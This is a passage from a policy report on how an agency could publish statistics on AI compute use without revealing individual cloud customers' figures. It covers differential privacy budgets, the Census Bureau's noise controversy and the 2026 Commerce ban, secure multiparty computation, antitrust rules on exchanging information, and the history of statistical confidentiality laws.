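A quarter is also about as long as the 90-day training run estimated earlier, so a quarterly total reveals little about when such a run started or finished. Monthly totals would reveal more. If a customer did all its computing for the quarter in one month, its privacy loss for that quarter would be three times as high with monthly reports as with quarterly ones.

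The agency should publish the count of customers above 100 million GPU-hours only once a year. An annual count at ε = 1 would be within two of the true number about 86% of the time, which is roughly as accurate as a regulator needs. If the agency split the same ε evenly across four quarterly counts, each would be within two only about 39% of the time. The agency has to include the privacy loss from the annual count in the same budget as the quarterly totals.

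The agency also has to leave room in its privacy budget for corrections, because providers will sometimes find mistakes in their billing records, and a revised total with fresh noise is a new release. If the agency revised every quarterly total once, it would publish eight figures a year instead of four, and the noise in each would rise from 10% to 14%. It would do better to wait a few weeks for the providers' corrections and publish each total once.

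## What the US Census Bureau's experience with noise shows

In 2021, the US Census Bureau published census results protected by differential privacy. Five years later, the Department of Commerce, which oversees the Bureau, banned random noise from its statistics. The 2020 census covered more than 330 million people, so its accuracy figures are a poor guide to how accurate a table of ten AI customers would be. But an agency publishing noisy compute statistics would face similar disputes over how much noise to add and whether users will accept it.

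### From secret swapping to public settings

The Bureau had altered census data long before 2020. *Confidentiality Protection in the 2020 US Census of Population and Housing* explains that until 1990 the Bureau mainly withheld unsafe tables, such as those covering fewer than five households in the 1970 census. Users disliked the gaps, and the Bureau decided that withholding tables did not fully prevent re-identification. For the 1990 census, it began swapping the records of similar households in different places. In 2000 and 2010, it swapped only households with the same numbers of people and adults, so each block's total population and voting-age population stayed exact.

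The Bureau kept important details of swapping secret, including how far apart two swapped households could be, so users could not calculate the resulting error. Many probably treated the figures as exact. After its simulated attack on the 2010 tables, the Bureau switched to differential privacy and published its method and settings. According to Ted, the 2020 figures were less accurate than those from 2010, and their errors were much easier to see. Many demographers and social scientists were angry about both.

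### How the 2020 system worked

The Bureau's software, called the TopDown Algorithm, worked from the whole country down to individual blocks:

1. The Bureau set a total privacy budget and divided it among six geographic levels: the nation, states, counties, tracts, groups of blocks, and blocks. It then divided each level's share among tables, such as race or voting age.
2. The software added random noise to the counts in each table. Tables with a smaller share of the budget got more noise.
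3. Starting with the national figures, the software replaced the noisy counts with nearby whole numbers that were not negative and added up correctly across levels. This step is called post-processing.

The Bureau kept a few figures exact, including each state's total population, which determines its seats in the House of Representatives, and the number of housing units in each block. It added noise to block populations, which it had not done in 2010.

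The first detailed release, in August 2021, gave states the data they needed to redraw voting districts. Its total ε was 19.61, with 17.14 for data on people and 2.47 for housing units. Taken alone, the guarantee at ε = 17.14 is very weak, because a published result could be about 28 million times as likely with a person's true answers as with different ones.

But an attacker trying to learn one fact about a person could use only part of that budget. The Bureau measured the privacy loss for data on people as ρ = 2.56 and allocated 35% of it to states, 31% to groups of blocks, and only 4% to individual blocks. If someone had lived in a different block of the same group, only the block-level counts would have changed. The privacy loss for which block in the group they lived in was therefore about ρ = 0.1, which corresponds to an ε of about 3.

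Customer A would benefit much less from dividing the budget this way. A's GPU-hours affect the national total, P's total and the total for large customers, so a competitor could combine the evidence from all three.

### Errors in the published counts

State populations had no added error. In spring 2021, the Bureau measured the error at lower levels by running its system on 2010 data with a total ε of 12.2. County populations were off by about five people on average, and block populations by about three. The final release used a larger ε, so its errors were probably smaller.

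An error of five people hardly matters in a county, which has about 100,000 residents on average, but an error of three matters more in a block, which had only 29 on average in 2010. Censuses also miss some people and count others twice. The Bureau estimated that these mistakes caused average errors of about 960 people per county and six per block, well above the errors from noise.

Post-processing caused a different kind of error. Suppose an agency publishes GPU-hours for 20 regions, where one region used 1,000 million and the other 19 used none. The agency adds Laplace noise with a scale of 10 million to each figure, then changes any negative figure to zero. About half of the empty regions end up at zero and the rest get a positive figure. They average 5 million GPU-hours each, or 95 million for all 19. If the regions must also add up to the exact national total, the agency has to subtract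 about 95 million from the region that did all the computing.

Removing negative numbers therefore tends to make small figures too high and large ones too low. An agency could avoid this bias by leaving the negative figures in, but it would then have to explain values such as −8 million GPU-hours for a region. The census also produced some impossible combinations, such as blocks that appeared to have residents but no occupied homes, because the Bureau protected data on people and housing separately.

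### Alabama's lawsuit

Alabama sued in March 2021 to stop the Bureau from using differential privacy. Federal law requires the Bureau to give states population figures for redistricting, and Alabama argued that deliberately altered figures did not meet this requirement. It also challenged the late delivery of the data.

On June 29, a panel of three federal judges refused to block the release. The Bureau had not yet published the final figures, so the panel considered any harm from the noise too speculative. Alabama dropped the case in September, after the data came out.

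The courts therefore never decided whether the Bureau could lawfully give states noisy figures for redistricting. A law on compute statistics could avoid this uncertainty by explicitly allowing the agency to publish altered figures, provided it also published their likely error.

### The order of June 4, 2026

The Department of Commerce issued its ban as Department Administrative Order 216-26. The order makes accurate and objective information a "primary objective" and ranks the permitted methods. The two agencies it covers, the Census Bureau and the Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA), should coarsen their statistics if they can. They may withhold figures only if the law rules out coarsening or if coarsening would make a product much less accurate or useful. They may not use noise infusion for any statistical product.

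The order does not list the banned techniques. *How Will Methodology Restrictions Affect Demographic and Economic Data?* (Jarosz, Lee and Dick, 2026), written by three critics of the order, summarizes the interpretation that Census Bureau leaders gave at a statistics conference on August 2. Under that interpretation, the ban covers swapping, random changes to data, methods with formal privacy guarantees and most uses of synthetic data (artificial records that imitate real ones). It allows probabilistic rounding and random subsampling, which involve chance but leave the underlying records unchanged.

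Probabilistic rounding could be useful for compute statistics. Ordinary rounding to the nearest 100 million always turns P's 434 million GPU-hours into 400 million. With probabilistic rounding, the agency would publish 400 million 66% of the time and 500 million 34% of the time, so the published figure would average 434 million. A reader who saw 400 million would know only that the true total was between 300 and 500 million.

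This would make subtraction less effective. In the earlier example with ordinary rounding, a reader could narrow P's total to a range 20 million wide. With probabilistic rounding, the range would be 80 to 180 million wide, depending on how the two figures were rounded. But the typical error in P's total would be about 47 million, or 11%, more than twice the error from square-root noise.

The ban also has several exceptions. According to the Census Bureau's *Understanding the New Disclosure Avoidance Policy*, the ban applies only to new products, so the 2020 census figures remain available. Bureau employees can still use noise in working papers and journal articles that carry a disclaimer. Some employment statistics will keep their noise for now, because the Bureau's agreements with the states that supply the data require it. Jarosz and colleagues put the number of such states at 12.

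### Delays and lost detail

The first major product to be delayed was the American Community Survey, which asks a sample of households about subjects such as income, housing and commuting. On August 4, the Bureau announced that it could not say when it would publish the 2025 one-year figures. More than 100 businesses, nonprofits and academic groups asked Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick to postpone the order, according to The Census Project's *Over 100 Incredibly Diverse Organizations Write to Lutnick Critical of Delay* (2026).

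The Bureau published the figures on October 29, about seven weeks later than usual. CTData's *The Census Bureau Has Implemented a New Disclosure Avoidance Policy* (2026) compares a sample of the new tables with those from the previous four years. The sample focused on tables with small numbers, where detail seemed most likely to be lost. The analysts found no conclusive evidence that the Bureau had systematically removed detail.

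This is encouraging, but it does not show that the data are as well protected as before. If the Bureau removed the noise and published the same tables, either the noise had added little protection or the new tables are riskier. Outsiders can't tell which without trying an attack. The one-year figures are easier to protect than most, because the main tables cover only places with at least 65,000 residents.

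The five-year figures are a harder test because they combine answers from five years, which lets the Bureau publish them for much smaller places. On December 4, the Census Bureau (2026) announced that it was working toward releasing the 2021–2025 edition in January 2027. Only the 2025 answers in that edition fall under the new rules. The 2025–2029 edition will be the first without any noise, so users may not see the full loss of detail for several years.

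*County Business Patterns*, the series on local employment, is closer to a compute table. The latest edition appears to be the 2023 data, which the Bureau announced on June 26, 2025, in *2023 County Business Patterns Now Available* (2025). On the same schedule, the 2024 data would have come out in June 2026, the month of the order. The Bureau has since warned that its published description of the method is out of date. Jarosz and colleagues report that the Bureau is considering "tiered access", which would give some users more detail than others.

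Judging by the older editions, users could lose more than half of the most detailed county figures if the Bureau went back to withholding. Most of the Bureau's main economic indicators already rely on withholding, so the order will barely affect them. One exception is the *Quarterly Financial Report*, which will switch back from noise to withholding.

The order has also disrupted the Bureau's plans for the 2030 census, which assumed it would use noise. The Bureau expects to release a demonstration dataset in mid-2027. Officials at the August conference warned that the last redistricting file without noise came from the 1980 census, and that that file had less detail on race, no voting-age population counts, and block-level figures for only some areas. However, *Confidentiality Protection* explains that swapping left the 1990 redistricting tables unchanged.

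The Bureau may not collect some details at all. Jarosz and colleagues cite leaked planning documents that give the order as a reason to leave race, ethnicity and sexual orientation out of the 2030 census form. Under a similar restriction, an agency running a compute survey that could not safely publish separate totals for training and inference might stop asking providers to separate them, even though the regulator could still have used the confidential answers.

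### Accuracy and public trust

Census Bureau officials defended the ban by arguing that noise changes figures in ways they struggle to explain to users, which can reduce trust in federal statistics. They also argued that how to balance detail, accuracy and confidentiality is a policy question, and the department has now put accuracy first.

This argument is stronger than many critics think. An agency that reports a total as between 400 and 500 million is making a true but imprecise statement, whereas an agency that adds noise and publishes 447 million knows the figure is probably wrong. A mayor who can count the houses on a block will notice an impossible census figure, and a technical explanation may not restore their confidence in the rest of the table.

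Agencies can also be too cautious about privacy. Goldschlag, an economist who worked at the Census Bureau for nearly 17 years, opposes the ban but agrees that the agencies often publish too little. He gives an example from 2022, when the Bureau planned to round wages and remove some geographic detail from survey records available to researchers. After users objected, the Bureau backed down and found less damaging methods. The example also shows that users can object as strongly to coarsening as to noise.

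The first argument against the ban is that the law still requires the agencies to protect confidential data. The order cannot override that duty, and the Bureau's acting director, George Cook, said the Bureau had not changed how it interprets the duty. Without noise, an agency usually has to publish less to give people the same protection. If it publishes the same detail, attackers can solve exact equations instead of estimating probabilities.

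The Bureau acknowledges that the permitted methods can reduce detail, especially for small places and groups. APDU, an association of data users, notes in *Explaining Department Administrative Order “Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products”* (2026) that even some critics of the 2020 method worry about the ban. It also argues that modern methods are often more accurate than rounding.

Whether noise or rounding is more accurate depends on the figure. If the agency rounds the national compute total to the nearest 100 million GPU-hours, the typical error is about 29 million and the largest possible error is 50 million. With the square-root noise described earlier, the typical error is about 32 million, and the error exceeds 50 million about one time in nine. Rounding is therefore slightly more accurate for this total, and it is much easier to explain.

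For P's total, however, noise protects A better than rounding does, because readers can use the other totals to narrow a rounded figure. Without noise, the agency would probably have to withhold P's total or publish a very wide range. The ban would therefore do little harm to a table with only a national total, but it would rule out most of the useful ways to publish figures for individual providers.

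Critics also fault the department for issuing the order without a public comment period or the expert review that usually precedes such a large change in method. Jarosz and colleagues report that officials offered anecdotes but no strong research to support the order. Several people at the conference accepted that the department could prioritize accuracy, but argued that the agencies' own experts should choose the methods. Brookings' *What's the noise?* reports that Senator Elizabeth Warren has also questioned whether the department consulted experts and had enough technical evidence.

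### Which agencies the ban covers

The order binds only the Census Bureau and BEA, not other parts of Commerce such as the Bureau of Industry and Security, which proposed the 2024 reporting rules for AI developers. It does not cover the Energy Information Administration, which is in the Department of Energy, or the Bureau of Labor Statistics, which is in the Department of Labor. States, companies and foreign statistical agencies can also keep using noise.

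If the Energy Information Administration added AI compute to its data-center survey, it could therefore protect the results with noise. It could even pay the Census Bureau to produce them, because the order exempts work that other agencies pay for if it uses no data covered by the Census Bureau's or BEA's confidentiality laws. But if the Census Bureau collected compute data under its own confidentiality law, the ban would apply to the published statistics.

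Other agencies may still face pressure to avoid noise. Officials at the August conference said that the White House Office of Management and Budget had repeatedly raised concerns about noise, and that agencies had coordinated the change. The office oversees federal statistical policy, so it could discourage the use of noise without formally banning it.

### Choosing a method for compute statistics

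Users of a new compute series would have no older figures to compare with the noisy ones, which is an advantage over the census. From the first release on, the agency should publish the likely error next to every figure. Some readers will still mistake noise for real changes, especially if a published total falls when A has announced that it is expanding. The agency would have less to explain if it rounded the national total.

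The agency could not copy the Bureau's practice of keeping important totals exact. Readers learn almost nothing about one resident from an exact state population, because even the smallest state has more than half a million people. But an exact national compute total can help them work out A's use by subtraction.

The choice of ε would also be more contentious for compute statistics. After users asked for more accurate data, the Bureau raised the total ε from 12.2 in the spring test to 19.61 in the final release. Ted argues that the Bureau chose the final settings to make the data as useful as possible with acceptable protection. With compute statistics, the best-organized users might want less accurate data. A, B and C would benefit from a small ε, which would hide their use and make the figures less useful to a regulator, and they would have lawyers and lobbyists to argue for it.

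So the agency should not negotiate ε privately with the companies it surveys. It could first state how accurate the figures must be, such as within 5% for the national total, and then calculate how closely a competitor could estimate A's use. Legislators or a public committee could decide whether that risk was acceptable. They would find this easier to judge than a choice between ε = 1 and ε = 10, and companies could challenge the calculation in public.

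Even a carefully chosen method may not last. The Bureau used swapping for three censuses but differential privacy for only one before the Commerce Department banned it. A future commerce secretary could withdraw the ban just as quickly, because it is a department order rather than a law. If Congress wrote a method into law, it would be harder for later administrations to remove, but also harder for the agency to fix if someone discovered a new attack.

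The agency would be safer building the main series from figures without added noise, such as rounded totals for the country, for large customers and for small customers. It could add noisy provider totals as a separate series. If a later government banned noise, users would lose the provider totals but could still measure national growth.

The agency should be careful about republishing old quarters after such a change. If it had published P's total as 447 million with noise added and later gave a range of 400 to 450 million, readers could combine the two to estimate the true total more accurately than from either one alone.

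## Whether competing providers can add up their figures without showing them

All the designs described so far rely on an agency that collects each provider's exact figures and protects them before publishing anything. Providers may not trust an agency with those figures, and they have even less reason to show them to one another. They could instead add noise to their own figures before sending them. Or they could calculate a noisy total together using secure multiparty computation, a group of methods for computing a joint result without revealing the inputs.

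### The cost of adding noise separately

Suppose the agency wants to count the customers that used more than 100 million GPU-hours, with ε = 1. In the invented quarter, each of the three providers has one such customer. A trusted agency would add up the three counts and add Laplace noise once, with a standard deviation of 1.41. If each provider instead adds that much noise to its own count, the noise in the total has a standard deviation of 2.4 (√3 × 1.41). The published count would then be within two of the true number about 63% of the time, compared with 86% for a trusted agency.

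| Arrangement | Who sees a provider's exact count | Standard deviation of noise |
|---|---|---|
| Each provider adds noise | Only that provider | 2.4 |
| A trusted agency adds noise | That provider and the agency | 1.4 |
| The providers compute a noisy total jointly | Only that provider | 1.4 |

The loss of accuracy grows with the number of parties adding noise. *Prio* (Corrigan-Gibbs and Boneh, 2017) gives an extreme example in which a million phones each report whether they have a certain app, but give the wrong answer 49% of the time. If 1% of the phones have the app, then about a third of the time the company collecting the answers will wrongly conclude that none do.

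For GPU-hours, the national total can be just as accurate when each provider adds its own noise. With the square-root noise described earlier, the errors in P's, Q's and R's totals are about 21, 19 and 15 million. These combine to 32 million, the same error as if the agency had added noise once to the national total, because the amount of noise depends on the size of the figure. However, the agency would still receive a noisy total from each provider, and P's would be a good estimate of A's use.

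### Adding up random shares

The simplest form of joint computation is additive secret sharing. Each provider splits its total into three random-looking numbers, called shares, and sends one to each of three servers run by different organizations. It picks the first two shares at random from 0 to 9,999, then chooses the third so that all three add up to its total modulo 10,000 (only the last four digits of the sum count). The table below shows one possible result, in millions of GPU-hours.

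| Provider | Total | Share for server 1 | Share for server 2 | Share for server 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 434 | 7,215 | 4,862 | 8,357 |
| Q | 346 | 1,930 | 6,407 | 2,009 |
| R | 220 | 5,588 | 9,143 | 5,489 |
| Sum, modulo 10,000 | 1,000 | 4,733 | 412 | 5,855 |

P's shares, for example, add up to 20,434, which leaves 434. Anyone who has only one or two of the shares learns nothing about P's total, because the missing shares could bring it to any value. Each server's operator adds up the three shares it received and publishes the sum. The three published sums add up to 11,000, which leaves the national total of 1,000.

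An exact total still reveals some information about the other providers. P can subtract its own 434 million and learn that Q and R together sold 566 million, and Q and R can do the same with their own figures. To prevent this, the operators could send their sums only to the agency, which would learn the national total but not any provider's figure. The agency could then round the total before publishing it.

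Repeating the calculation also makes differencing possible. If R missed the deadline and the others computed a total without it, subtracting that total from a later one that included R would reveal R's 220 million. Corrigan-Gibbs and Boneh suggest waiting until enough participants have submitted their data, which for three providers means all of them. They also suggest adding noise.

The operators can add this noise before anyone sees the total. For the count of large customers, each could contribute a random amount, chosen so that the three amounts add up to noise with a standard deviation of 1.4. But each operator could subtract its own contribution, which would reduce the standard deviation to about 1.2, and two operators working together could reduce it to 0.8. To prevent this, they can generate the noise by combining random bits that stay split into shares, so that no operator knows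 any part of the noise. According to Corrigan-Gibbs and Boneh, existing methods can keep the exact total hidden as long as at least one operator is honest.

### Checking inputs that nobody can see

Because the inputs are hidden, nobody can notice an absurd one. If R submitted 9,220 instead of 220, the computed national total would be zero. Prio, a system designed by Corrigan-Gibbs and Boneh, lets the operators check that an input is within a permitted range without seeing it.

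Each provider splits not only its total into shares but also the total's binary digits. With ten digits, Q's 346 becomes 0101011010. The operators then check that the digits represent the submitted total and that each digit d is either 0 or 1, which is true only if

d × (d − 1) = 0

Ten binary digits cannot represent a number above 1,023, so no provider can submit more than 1,023 million GPU-hours.

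The operators can do additions directly on their shares, but multiplying two numbers is harder when each operator has only a share of each. The provider therefore does the multiplications and sends the operators shares of a proof that it did them correctly:

1. The provider encodes the numbers it multiplied as points on two polynomials, f and g, and the results as points on a third, h, which should equal f × g.
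2. The operators choose a random point and check whether h equals f × g there.
3. If any of the multiplications is wrong, h and f × g are different polynomials. They can match at only a few points, so the check almost always fails.

Prio requires the modulus to be a prime number. With ten multiplications, a false proof passes with a probability of at most 21 divided by the modulus. That limit is about 0.2% for a modulus near 10,000 and practically zero for the 39-digit modulus that Corrigan-Gibbs and Boneh suggest.

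The proof shows only that an input is possible, so R could report 120 million GPU-hours instead of 220 million and pass every check. Only an audit of R's billing records would reveal the difference.

The operators can cheat too. Prio keeps the inputs secret as long as at least one operator is honest, but it guarantees a correct total only if all of them are. If the operator of server 2 published 312 instead of 412, the national total would fall to 900 million, and the range checks would not catch it. Corrigan-Gibbs and Boneh considered protecting the total against dishonest operators but decided that the benefit probably did not justify the drawbacks. With three servers, protecting the total against one dishonest operator would let any two operators uncover the inputs together.

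The providers probably should not run all the servers themselves, since some may want the total to look smaller. The agency, an independent auditor and one of the providers could each run a server.

### Customers who use several clouds

Customers who use several clouds do not distort a sum of GPU-hours, but they can make a count of large customers too low or too high. As described earlier, the providers would miss customer K if it bought 60 million GPU-hours from each of two of them. If K bought 120 million from each, they would count it twice.

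Double counting also weakens privacy. If each provider adds noise at ε = 1, a customer above the threshold at all three is protected only at ε = 3. To protect that customer at ε = 1 in a joint count, the providers would need to add noise with a standard deviation of 4.2, which is more than the true count of three.

Joint computation can solve this by matching customers privately. The providers first agree on a long list of companies, identified by a number such as a tax number. Each provider then submits shares of its GPU-hours for every company on the list, entering zero for companies that aren't its customers. The operators add up each company's shares, test whether the sum exceeds 100 million and reveal only how many companies passed. K would count once in either case, so the noise could stay at 1.4.

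Comparing two secret numbers takes more computation than adding them, but it is practical. *Practical Applications of Secure Multiparty Computation* (Talviste, 2015) describes a 2008 auction of sugar beet contracts in Denmark that used about 12 secret comparisons to find the market price. The calculation took about 30 minutes for 1,229 bidders. The buyer, the growers' association and the technology project each took part in the computation, so the buyer and the growers did not have to trust each other.

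Talviste also describes an Estonian project that used private matching to link about 16 million tax records to 200,000 education records, to study whether working while at university delays graduation. Companies are probably harder to match than students, because a developer may buy compute through several subsidiaries with different tax numbers. Because nobody can see the records, a statistician couldn't look through them for likely matches, so the providers would have to agree beforehand on which subsidiaries belong together.

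### Joint computation in practice

In 2011, an Estonian technology association, ITL, used secret sharing to collect financial figures from its members, including employee numbers, labor costs and exports. It invited 29 companies to the first round, and 17 supplied figures for the full year. Bogdanov, Talviste and Willemson report in *Deploying secure multi-party computation for financial data analysis* that about half of the 12 companies that answered a survey had taken part only because they considered the system secure.

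Three members hosted the servers, but the same person administered all of them and could have put the shares back together. According to Talviste, ITL used the system twice in 2011 and then switched to a more open method because its board no longer felt the extra privacy was necessary. Cloud providers might also come to trust an agency after a few rounds, but their figures are probably more sensitive.

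The format of ITL's reports would not be safe for data on compute use, because they listed every company's value for each indicator in order of size, though without names. A similar list of customers' GPU-hours would start with 400 million, and everyone in the industry would know that this figure was customer A's.

The Boston Women's Workforce Council has used joint computation for longer, to measure gender and racial pay gaps. Employers submit encrypted payroll data every two years. Participation grew from 69 employers with 112,600 employees in 2016 to 134 with 156,000 in 2021, according to the council's *Gender and Racial wage Gaps in Boston by the Numbers*. Boston University's *The Boston Women's Workforce Council Finds a 30% Decline* (2023) reports that the gender pay gap had shrunk by 30% in the 2023 study. Participation is voluntary, so some of the change may reflect which employers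 took part.

Massachusetts has since adopted the technology for pay reports that employers must file by law. Researchers and officials can see only aggregates, according to Boston University's *BU Data Platform Will Help Massachusetts Track, and Work to Close*. This is a useful precedent for compute statistics because it shows that a government can require companies to report without collecting their individual figures in readable form.

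MIT's SCRAM project is closer in size to what a survey of cloud providers would be. It combined data on about 50 cyberattacks and other security incidents from six or seven companies (published counts differ) without revealing any company's losses. TechBeacon's *How MIT's SCRAM could break the cyber-attack logjam* reports that three types of security failure had each cost more than $1 million. *Advancing SCRAM*, a 2024 MIT thesis, develops additional privacy protection for small datasets like this one.

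Abbe, Khandani and Lo (2011) designed joint computation methods for financial regulation, which let firms calculate their combined risks without a trusted third party. They argued that the industry's reliance on trade secrets can hide important risks from regulators, which is also a concern with AI compute.

### What antitrust law allows

Even if nobody sees the individual figures, the total could weaken competition between providers. If P learned that its rivals' combined sales had stopped growing, it might delay building new data centers and keep its prices high.

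US antitrust agencies used to define a "safety zone" for information exchanges that they would normally not challenge. It came from policy statements on health care first issued in 1993, but companies in other industries also relied on it. A third party had to run the survey, and the data had to be more than three months old. Each statistic also had to combine data from at least five providers, none of which could account for more than 25% of it. The invented quarter would fail because it has only three providers, and two of their shares (43%, 35% and 22%) are above 25%.

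The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) withdrew the statements in 2023. They also withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors in December 2024, according to the American Action Forum's *AI, Algorithmic Pricing, and Information Exchanges*. In February 2026 the agencies asked for public comments on possible new guidance and were still working on it in July, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026). Companies therefore have no general numerical test for whether an exchange is safe.

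The best recent guide to the US position is a case against Agri Stats, a company that collected data from competing meat processors and sold them detailed reports. According to the complaint in the Federal Register's *United States et al. v. Agri Stats, Inc* (2026), the head of one chicken producer told investors in 2009 that it made no sense to increase production, because Agri Stats data showed that competitors were not planning to.

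According to the Justice Department's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2026), exchanging information is riskier if the information is recent, detailed, reliable and closely related to prices, output or costs. It also matters whether only one side of the market can see it. The department warned that even averages and anonymous figures can harm competition. Its economic expert estimated that after processors stopped using Agri Stats, pork prices fell by up to 14.7% and turkey prices by up to 13.6%.

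Under the proposed settlement, Agri Stats may no longer share sales reports or most figures for individual companies. Statistics covering at least half of a market segment's sales must include at least three processors, none with more than 70% of the data. The data must be at least 45 days old on average, or 90 days old if it reflects production decisions. Customers must also be able to buy most reports. The national compute total would meet the requirements for the number and size of contributors. If the agency published it six weeks after the quarter ended, the data would be nearly 90 days old on average. But the settlement binds only Agri Stats, so meeting its terms would not protect cloud providers from a lawsuit.

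The department argues that competitors can coordinate more easily when they trust one another's figures, for example because a third party has audited them. This creates a difficulty for compute statistics, because a regulator would also want audits to make sure its totals are accurate. The regulator could reduce this conflict by keeping the exact audited total to itself and publishing a rounded one.

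The European Commission's 2023 guidelines on cooperation between competitors also leave companies to assess each exchange individually. The Commission considers aggregated data much less risky if individual companies' figures are hard to recognize, but warns that even aggregates can help companies coordinate in some highly concentrated markets.

AI companies have less reason to expect special treatment in the United States after officials criticized their request for an antitrust exemption that would let them slow down AI development together. The Trump administration called the request "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. The FTC's chair, Andrew Ferguson, also questioned the companies' sincerity, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*. Adding up past GPU-hours is much less drastic than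 agreeing to limit development, but officials may still be suspicious if the largest providers set up the system for doing it themselves.

Providers would face less antitrust risk if Congress required them to take part. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US law against anticompetitive information exchanges, applies to agreements between companies, and a provider that submits data because a statute requires it has not agreed to anything with its competitors. Congress could also specify who receives the exact total, how long the agency must wait before publishing, and whether customers get the same information as providers.

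## Whether the law can keep statistical data away from enforcers

Joint computation hides exact figures from everyone, including a statistician who wants to check them. Congress could instead let a statistical agency see the figures and forbid it to pass them on. Such a law is a statistical firewall, which bars the government from using data against those who supplied it for statistics. The agency could audit Q's billing records and notice a customer who buys from two providers, while the regulator would see only totals. US statistical agencies have resisted requests for companies' data for more than a century, with mixed results.

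### What the two main laws forbid

The Confidential Information Protection and Statistical Efficiency Act (CIPSEA), which Congress passed in 2002 and reenacted in 2019, covers data that a federal agency collects only for statistics and promises to keep confidential. The U.S. Code's *Public Printing and Documents* (2022) allows the agency to use the data to describe groups, but not for regulation, law enforcement or anything else that affects a particular respondent's rights or benefits. The agency also may not release the data under the Freedom of Information Act.

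The act defines a respondent as anyone who files the data or is the subject of them. If P reported A's 400 million GPU-hours, the act would protect A as well as P. Data count as identifiable if someone could reasonably infer the respondent's identity, even indirectly. P's exact total would nearly reveal A's use, so a regulator would probably get only the same kind of protected tables as the public.

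Under the U.S. Code, an employee who knowingly gives protected data to someone not entitled to receive them commits a felony and faces up to five years in prison, a fine of up to $250,000, or both. This penalty does not apply to the investigator who receives the data.

CIPSEA has a few exceptions:

- The agency may disclose identifiable data if the respondent consents and the head of the agency approves.
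- It may give prosecutors a filing that contains false statistical information. If Q deliberately left out customer D, its report could become evidence against it.
- Congress may obtain data for a statistical purpose, such as overseeing the agency's work.
- Outside researchers and officials from other agencies may work with the data as sworn agents, but only on statistics.

Researchers who use the Energy Information Administration's (EIA) confidential data at its headquarters must take training and sign a nondisclosure agreement (EIA, *Agency Information Collection Request for Comments*, 2026). An AI regulator's analyst could perhaps help compile compute statistics on similar terms, but could not take A's figure back to the regulator. The act has no exception for emergencies.

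Title 13 of the U.S. Code forbids the Census Bureau to use the information it collects for anything but statistics, or to publish data that identify a particular business. Only sworn employees of the Department of Commerce may examine individual reports, and disclosing them can lead to five years in prison. The department includes the Bureau of Industry and Security, which proposed the 2024 reporting rules for AI developers, so keeping the data from enforcers depends on the limit on use as much as the limit on access.

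### Why the Defense Production Act is different

Those 2024 rules relied on the Defense Production Act, whose confidentiality clause is much weaker. It restricts publishing and disclosing companies' information but does not limit the government to statistical use, so the Bureau of Industry and Security could have used a developer's answers to decide whether to investigate that developer. The president can also lift the restriction in the interest of national defense, and the maximum prison term for a violation is one year.

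The clause may not even stop one agency from sharing answers with another. In 1999, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch on the law, took the view that agencies may presumptively exchange commercial regulatory information for legitimate government purposes unless a statute explicitly forbids it. An earlier opinion, summarized in the Knight Institute's *Disclosure of Information Collected Under the Export Administration Act*, concluded that Commerce could give confidential trade information to law enforcement and intelligence agencies despite an export law that restricted its release. Neither opinion was about the Defense Production Act, but a company would be unwise to assume that the act's confidentiality clause keeps its answers from prosecutors.

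### The wartime repeal

The first big dispute over business data came soon after Congress made the Census Bureau permanent in 1902. *Federal Statistical Confidentiality and Business Data* (Anderson and Seltzer, 2005) recounts how the secretary of commerce and labor ordered the Bureau to open manufacturers' census forms to officials investigating large corporations. The census director refused, and the cabinet sided with him. In 1910, President Taft publicly promised that the census had nothing to do with taxation or law enforcement. A few years later, the Wilson administration used the census answers to find and prosecute men avoiding the draft.

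By 1929, Congress had written confidentiality into the census law. In 1939, the Justice Department proposed letting military intelligence and the FBI see individual answers, and President Roosevelt agreed not to send the bill to Congress. In 1941, a new census director proposed a similar change. It passed the Senate but stalled in the House until the attack on Pearl Harbor. In March 1942, the Second War Powers Act allowed the secretary of commerce to give any record to any agency whose head requested it in writing for use in the war.

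In August 1943, the Secret Service asked the Census Bureau for a list of all Japanese Americans in Washington while investigating reported threats to the president, according to the Los Angeles Times (2007). The Bureau supplied individuals' data. Scientific American's *The U.S. Census Bureau Gave Up Names of Japanese-Americans in WW II* reports that Seltzer and Anderson also found references to five later requests from law enforcement or surveillance agencies, none about Japanese Americans. Congress restored the confidentiality of census data in 1947.

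The Bureau did not break the law, because Congress had changed it. The 1942 act covered records "now or hereafter in the possession" of the department, so it applied to answers people had already given under the old promise. No confidentiality law can rule out a similar repeal. A compute agency could limit the damage by deleting customers' names soon after checking each quarter's figures, though it would then struggle to correct old totals or follow the same customer over time.

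Withholding names would not have prevented all the harm. In 2000, the Census Bureau apologized for providing aggregate data that helped the military remove Japanese Americans from the West Coast, according to History News Network's *In 1943, Census released Japanese Americans' individual data*. A table showing where a small group lives can help the government act against the whole group. Officials could likewise use a table of foreign customers' compute use by region to decide which data centers to investigate first.

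### St. Regis and the company's own copy

A second wartime law, the Federal Reports Act of December 1942, caused disputes between agencies for longer. It let one agency give confidential data to another if the second could itself require the same information under threat of criminal penalties. Statistical agencies thought this would spare companies from answering the same questions twice. The Justice Department's antitrust lawyers and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) argued that their subpoena powers entitled them to companies' statistical reports. The Census Bureau kept refusing to hand the reports over, and in 1953 the FTC's chair complained that this forced the commission to collect the same data again.

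The FTC then asked the companies for the data instead. While investigating acquisitions by the St. Regis Paper Company, it demanded the company's file copies of its census forms. The forms were marked "Confidential" and carried a promise that the government could not use them for taxation, investigation or regulation. According to the U.S. Supreme Court's opinion in *St. Regis Paper Company v. United States* (1961), the Commerce Department and the Bureau of the Budget thought the copies were protected and openly disagreed with the FTC and the Antitrust Division, which thought they were not.

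The court ruled 6–3 for the FTC. The majority reasoned that the census law restricted the officials who received the reports but did not protect copies that a company kept. Justice Black dissented, arguing that the government had promised protection from investigation in general and that every part of the government should keep that promise.

According to the House Committee on Post Office and Civil Service's *Confidentiality of Census Reports* (1962), the Commerce Department told Congress that the decision had done real harm. It said that some companies had destroyed their file copies and that survey responses had deteriorated, but its letter gave no figures. The FTC, however, had sent well over 100 requests giving companies the option of supplying copies of their census reports, and a quick check found no company that had objected. The FTC also suggested that the Census Bureau could keep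 the copies itself and lend them to companies when the next form was due.

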